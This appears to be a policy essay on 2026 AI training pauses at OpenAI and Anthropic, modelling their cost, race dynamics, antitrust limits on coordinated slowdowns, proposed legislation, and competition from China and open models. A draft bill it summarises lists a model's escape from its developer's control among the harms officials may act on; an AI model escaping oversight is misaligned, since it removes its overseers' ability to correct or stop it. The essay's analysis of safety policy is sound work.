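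The pauses add up to 25 days. If all progress had stopped for that long, OpenAI would have fallen behind by a factor of about 1.15, but some work went on, so the true figure is presumably smaller. The new monitoring may slow development more, because OpenAI estimates that it adds about 20% to the computing needed to run the monitored models. With a fixed number of chips, the company could do only about 83% as much of that work as before, for as long as the monitoring continues.

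OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published during the September pause, proposes structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement-learning run continues. This would bring OpenAI closer in form to a training licence, except that the company would approve its own runs.

On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had moved the pretraining of its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. Pretraining is the first stage of building a model, in which it learns patterns from a very large body of data. He said no specific incident had prompted the delay and that it would last longer if the company was dissatisfied with its progress on safety, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. The company also moved more than 100 employees to work on alignment, security, monitoring and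 safeguards.

By the same arithmetic, a six-week delay slows development by a factor of 1.27. But METR estimated in November that Anthropic was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, largely with the help of AI. Progress that took 52 weeks at the old pace would take 26 at the new one, or 32 with the delay, so Anthropic would still be moving much faster than the year before.

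Tech Trenches objects that no outsider saw the original date of Anthropic's delayed pretraining run or can check the new one. But Anthropic had already told investors about a delay of more than a month in its share prospectus of 26 October. The blog accepts that the company moved something, because a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk. It is less impressed by how much Anthropic gave up, since the company released Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November, during the delay.

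OpenAI also kept giving its customers new products, releasing GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November although it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra for safety reasons. Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day of Amodei's announcement, which suggests that investors did not fear the delay, although index funds had to buy the shares that day regardless.

### Why one company hesitates to slow down alone

OpenAI says its pause put it at a competitive disadvantage and that it could not know whether other laboratories applied comparable standards, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026). *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2016) models this problem as a race between several teams to build the first very powerful AI, in which each team can go faster by taking fewer precautions.

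Each team has a level of capability and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins, and its safety level is the probability that its AI causes no disaster. A team gets 1 if it wins safely, 1 − *e* if a rival wins safely, and 0 if there is a disaster, where *e* stands for enmity, or how much the team minds losing.

Take two teams that know each other's capability. The leader is ahead by *g* and chooses safety *s*. The follower can overtake only by cutting its own safety to just below *s* − *g*, so trying to win is worth about *s* − *g* to it. Letting the leader win is worth *s*(1 − *e*). The follower therefore takes the gamble if:

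s − g > s(1 − e), which simplifies to s > g/e

The leader can stay ahead only if its safety level is no higher than *g*/*e*, its lead divided by enmity. If the lead is 0.3 and enmity is 0.5, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.6, and the chance of disaster is 40%. If the lead shrinks to 0.15, it chooses 0.3, and the chance of disaster rises to 70%.

The model gives some support to licensing only a few firms, since extra teams can increase the danger. It also suggests that officials should be careful about delaying only the leader, because that narrows the gap and encourages everyone to hurry. The June export controls applied only to Anthropic. A minimum safety level works better if every serious competitor has to meet it, including those abroad. Sharing some of the winner's profits would also help by lowering enmity.

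In Armstrong and colleagues' model, the danger can grow as teams learn more about one another's capabilities and their own. Evaluators embedded in several companies should therefore be discreet about which company is ahead, though they can still report on safety. The model simplifies a great deal, since it has one race with one winner, whereas developers release several models a year and can often repair a fault before the next release.

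In *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, Acemoglu and Lensman (2024) study how quickly society should adopt a powerful technology whose dangers it does not yet understand. In their model, sectors of the economy can switch to the new technology, but a disaster may reveal that it is harmful, and some of the sectors using it may not be able to switch back in time. Waiting lets society learn about the dangers before too many sectors are using the technology.

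An invented example shows how waiting helps. Suppose a technology has a 20% chance of being dangerous, and a dangerous one has a 50% chance of causing a recognisable disaster in any year. After one year without a disaster, the chance that it is dangerous falls to about 11%, and after two to about 6%. It makes sense to use the technology in a few places at first and adopt it faster as confidence grows. If the damage would grow with the technology's productivity, faster technical progress can be a reason for slower adoption.

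In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, firms adopt a new technology too quickly when they do not pay for all the harm they cause. Applying one rule to every sector helps but is usually not the best policy, because a failure in a power grid, say, does a different amount of damage from one in a translation service. Licensing the few companies that build models would therefore need to be combined with rules on where people use them. Staged access through trusted partners is closer to what Acemoglu and Lensman recommend, provided the early users report what goes wrong.

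Their argument is about the use of AI, so a society could follow it without slowing training at all. However, rapid training makes what society learns from using each model less useful, because two years without problems from one model are less reassuring if developers have replaced it six times since.

### Proposals to slow down together

In his September essay, Amodei proposed that developers coordinate to slow the improvement of their models while safety work catches up. This was the second of his three proposed steps, after embedded evaluators and before cooperation between governments. Sam Altman and Elon Musk supported the essay the same day, and Google DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, also backed it.

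A company can slow down on its own without breaking competition law, but an agreement between competitors to slow down is riskier, because the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust statute, forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. *AI Pacing Agreements*, a guide by the law firm Holland & Knight for companies considering such a deal, warns that opponents could describe the deal as an agreement to restrict output or slow innovation. The National Cooperative Research and Production Act gives joint research some protection, but it is poorly suited to an agreement to do less research.

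Good intentions may not be a defence for AI developers who agree to slow development. *Les géants de l'IA veulent ralentir* (Loupia, 2026) cites a case against carmakers as a precedent. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to clean diesel exhaust better than the law required. Although AI developers would be holding back a danger rather than a public benefit, their agreement would also limit technical development.

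AI companies asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad exemption, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (Gold, 2026) reports that some senators had already tried to put one into the annual defence bill. The administration called the companies' request "moat-digging", meaning an attempt to keep competitors out. Trump also rejected the reason for slowing down. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Google face antitrust lawsuit* quotes him as calling the idea of AI taking over the world and destroying humanity a "HOAX".

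The companies may not need the full antitrust exemption they asked for. Miller, in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, argues that existing law leaves more room for collective safety work than the debate suggests. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request for an exemption a ruse. Altman said OpenAI did not need to wait for one to start building confidence in its safety. Sharing the details of a dangerous flaw is much easier to defend than agreeing not to train larger models before a set date. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) asked several contributors about the harder case, in which companies agree to slow or coordinate the arrival of new capabilities.

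A court may have to consider how far these arrangements slow development. Four subscribers to AI services have filed a proposed class action that accuses Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI of agreeing to slow development, making paid subscriptions less valuable. They date the coordination to July, when leading laboratories signed a statement saying that competition discouraged any of them from slowing alone. The plaintiffs accept that development needs to slow for safety but object to companies arranging it privately. They will have to prove an agreement existed, and public praise for an essay is weak evidence of one.

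A statute would avoid most of this difficulty, because companies can obey a law without making promises to one another. In November Amodei called for legislation that would block the training or deployment of models above certain capability thresholds unless safety had improved to match. In a draft bill it had earlier shared with Congress, Anthropic was much more cautious about giving officials the power to stop a model.

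Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) explains that under the draft the Commerce Department could block a model's release or use only by asking a federal judge. The department would have to show a foreseeable, near-term risk that a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model's escape from its developer's control would cause more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. No other federal agency could suspend a model. The draft would have made delays like those of June harder to impose and, as Baker Botts describes it, did not provide for stopping a training run.

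Altman and Greg Brockman made a different proposal within hours of Amodei's November essay. They want common standards to limit how far AI may exceed human abilities. Companies would have to prove that their safeguards are adequate before passing each limit. OpenAI would base the limits partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, concedes that laboratories would struggle to compare their scores and that the measure does not capture gains from step-by-step reasoning. The proposal does not specify who would enforce the limits.

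### Forces that speed development up

Working with government can delay a release but also speed up development of the next model. National security agencies have orders to adopt frontier AI quickly, so a developer that passes review also gains a large customer. If dealing with officials also keeps newcomers out, the leading developers can charge more and spend the extra money on training. If that protection raised revenue by 5%, a developer with annual revenue of $65 billion would gain $3.25 billion a year, about six times what the 30-day delay would cost it.

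Help with electricity could matter more, since developers cannot train larger models without power for their data centres. In July 2025 Trump ordered agencies to speed up permits for large data centres, and in November 2026 the Senate voted 73 to 25 to advance a bill on federal permits. A permit that opened a data centre three months early could more than make up for a 30-day review. Companies that don't submit their models can also get this help, so not all of it counts as a reward for cooperation. But voters passed more than 40 ballot measures in 2026 to restrict data centres, according to Crowell & Moring.

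Rivalry with China is the usual argument against any delay. Amodei estimates that Chinese models are rarely more than six to twelve months behind American ones. By that estimate, if every American developer matched Anthropic's six weeks and Chinese developers did not, the delay would use up between 12% and 23% of the American lead. In the race model, a shorter lead also reduces safety.

Controls on chip exports can recover some of that time by slowing China, but Washington has applied them unevenly. By May the Commerce Department had approved the sale of nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips to Chinese buyers, Lau and colleagues report. None had shipped by then, and Nvidia has since halted shipments of its H200 chips to China. China Daily, a state newspaper, dismissed Amodei's plan as a club whose founders wrote the rules before announcing the guest list, so an agreement for both countries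 to slow down does not look close.

### Open models about four months behind

Recent estimates put open models about four months behind the best closed ones. The strongest open models come mainly from China, and Amodei estimates a longer lag for Chinese models, so the gap depends on what one measures. With a four-month lag, a capability that officials keep off the market in January may be available in an open model by May, with safeguards that a user can remove. The federal framework does not cover open models, and a licence for American developers would not bind Chinese developers.

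This limits how long a hold on a closed model can be useful. A 30-day delay shrinks the closed model's lead over its open competitors from four months to three, which few customers would notice. If the delay lasted much longer than four months, customers could get the capability elsewhere, and the American developer would lose sales without keeping the capability from anyone.

The two delays may be connected. Some developers of open models rely on distilling closed ones, which requires access to them. A later public release of the closed models would therefore slow these developers too, although they would still make progress through their own research.

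Even a short delay can help defenders. If a hospital gets a model capable of hacking 30 days before the public does, and an equivalent open model appears four months after the public release, the hospital has about five months to find and fix its security weaknesses before attackers can use a version without safeguards. Whether it finishes in time depends mostly on how quickly its staff can install the fixes.
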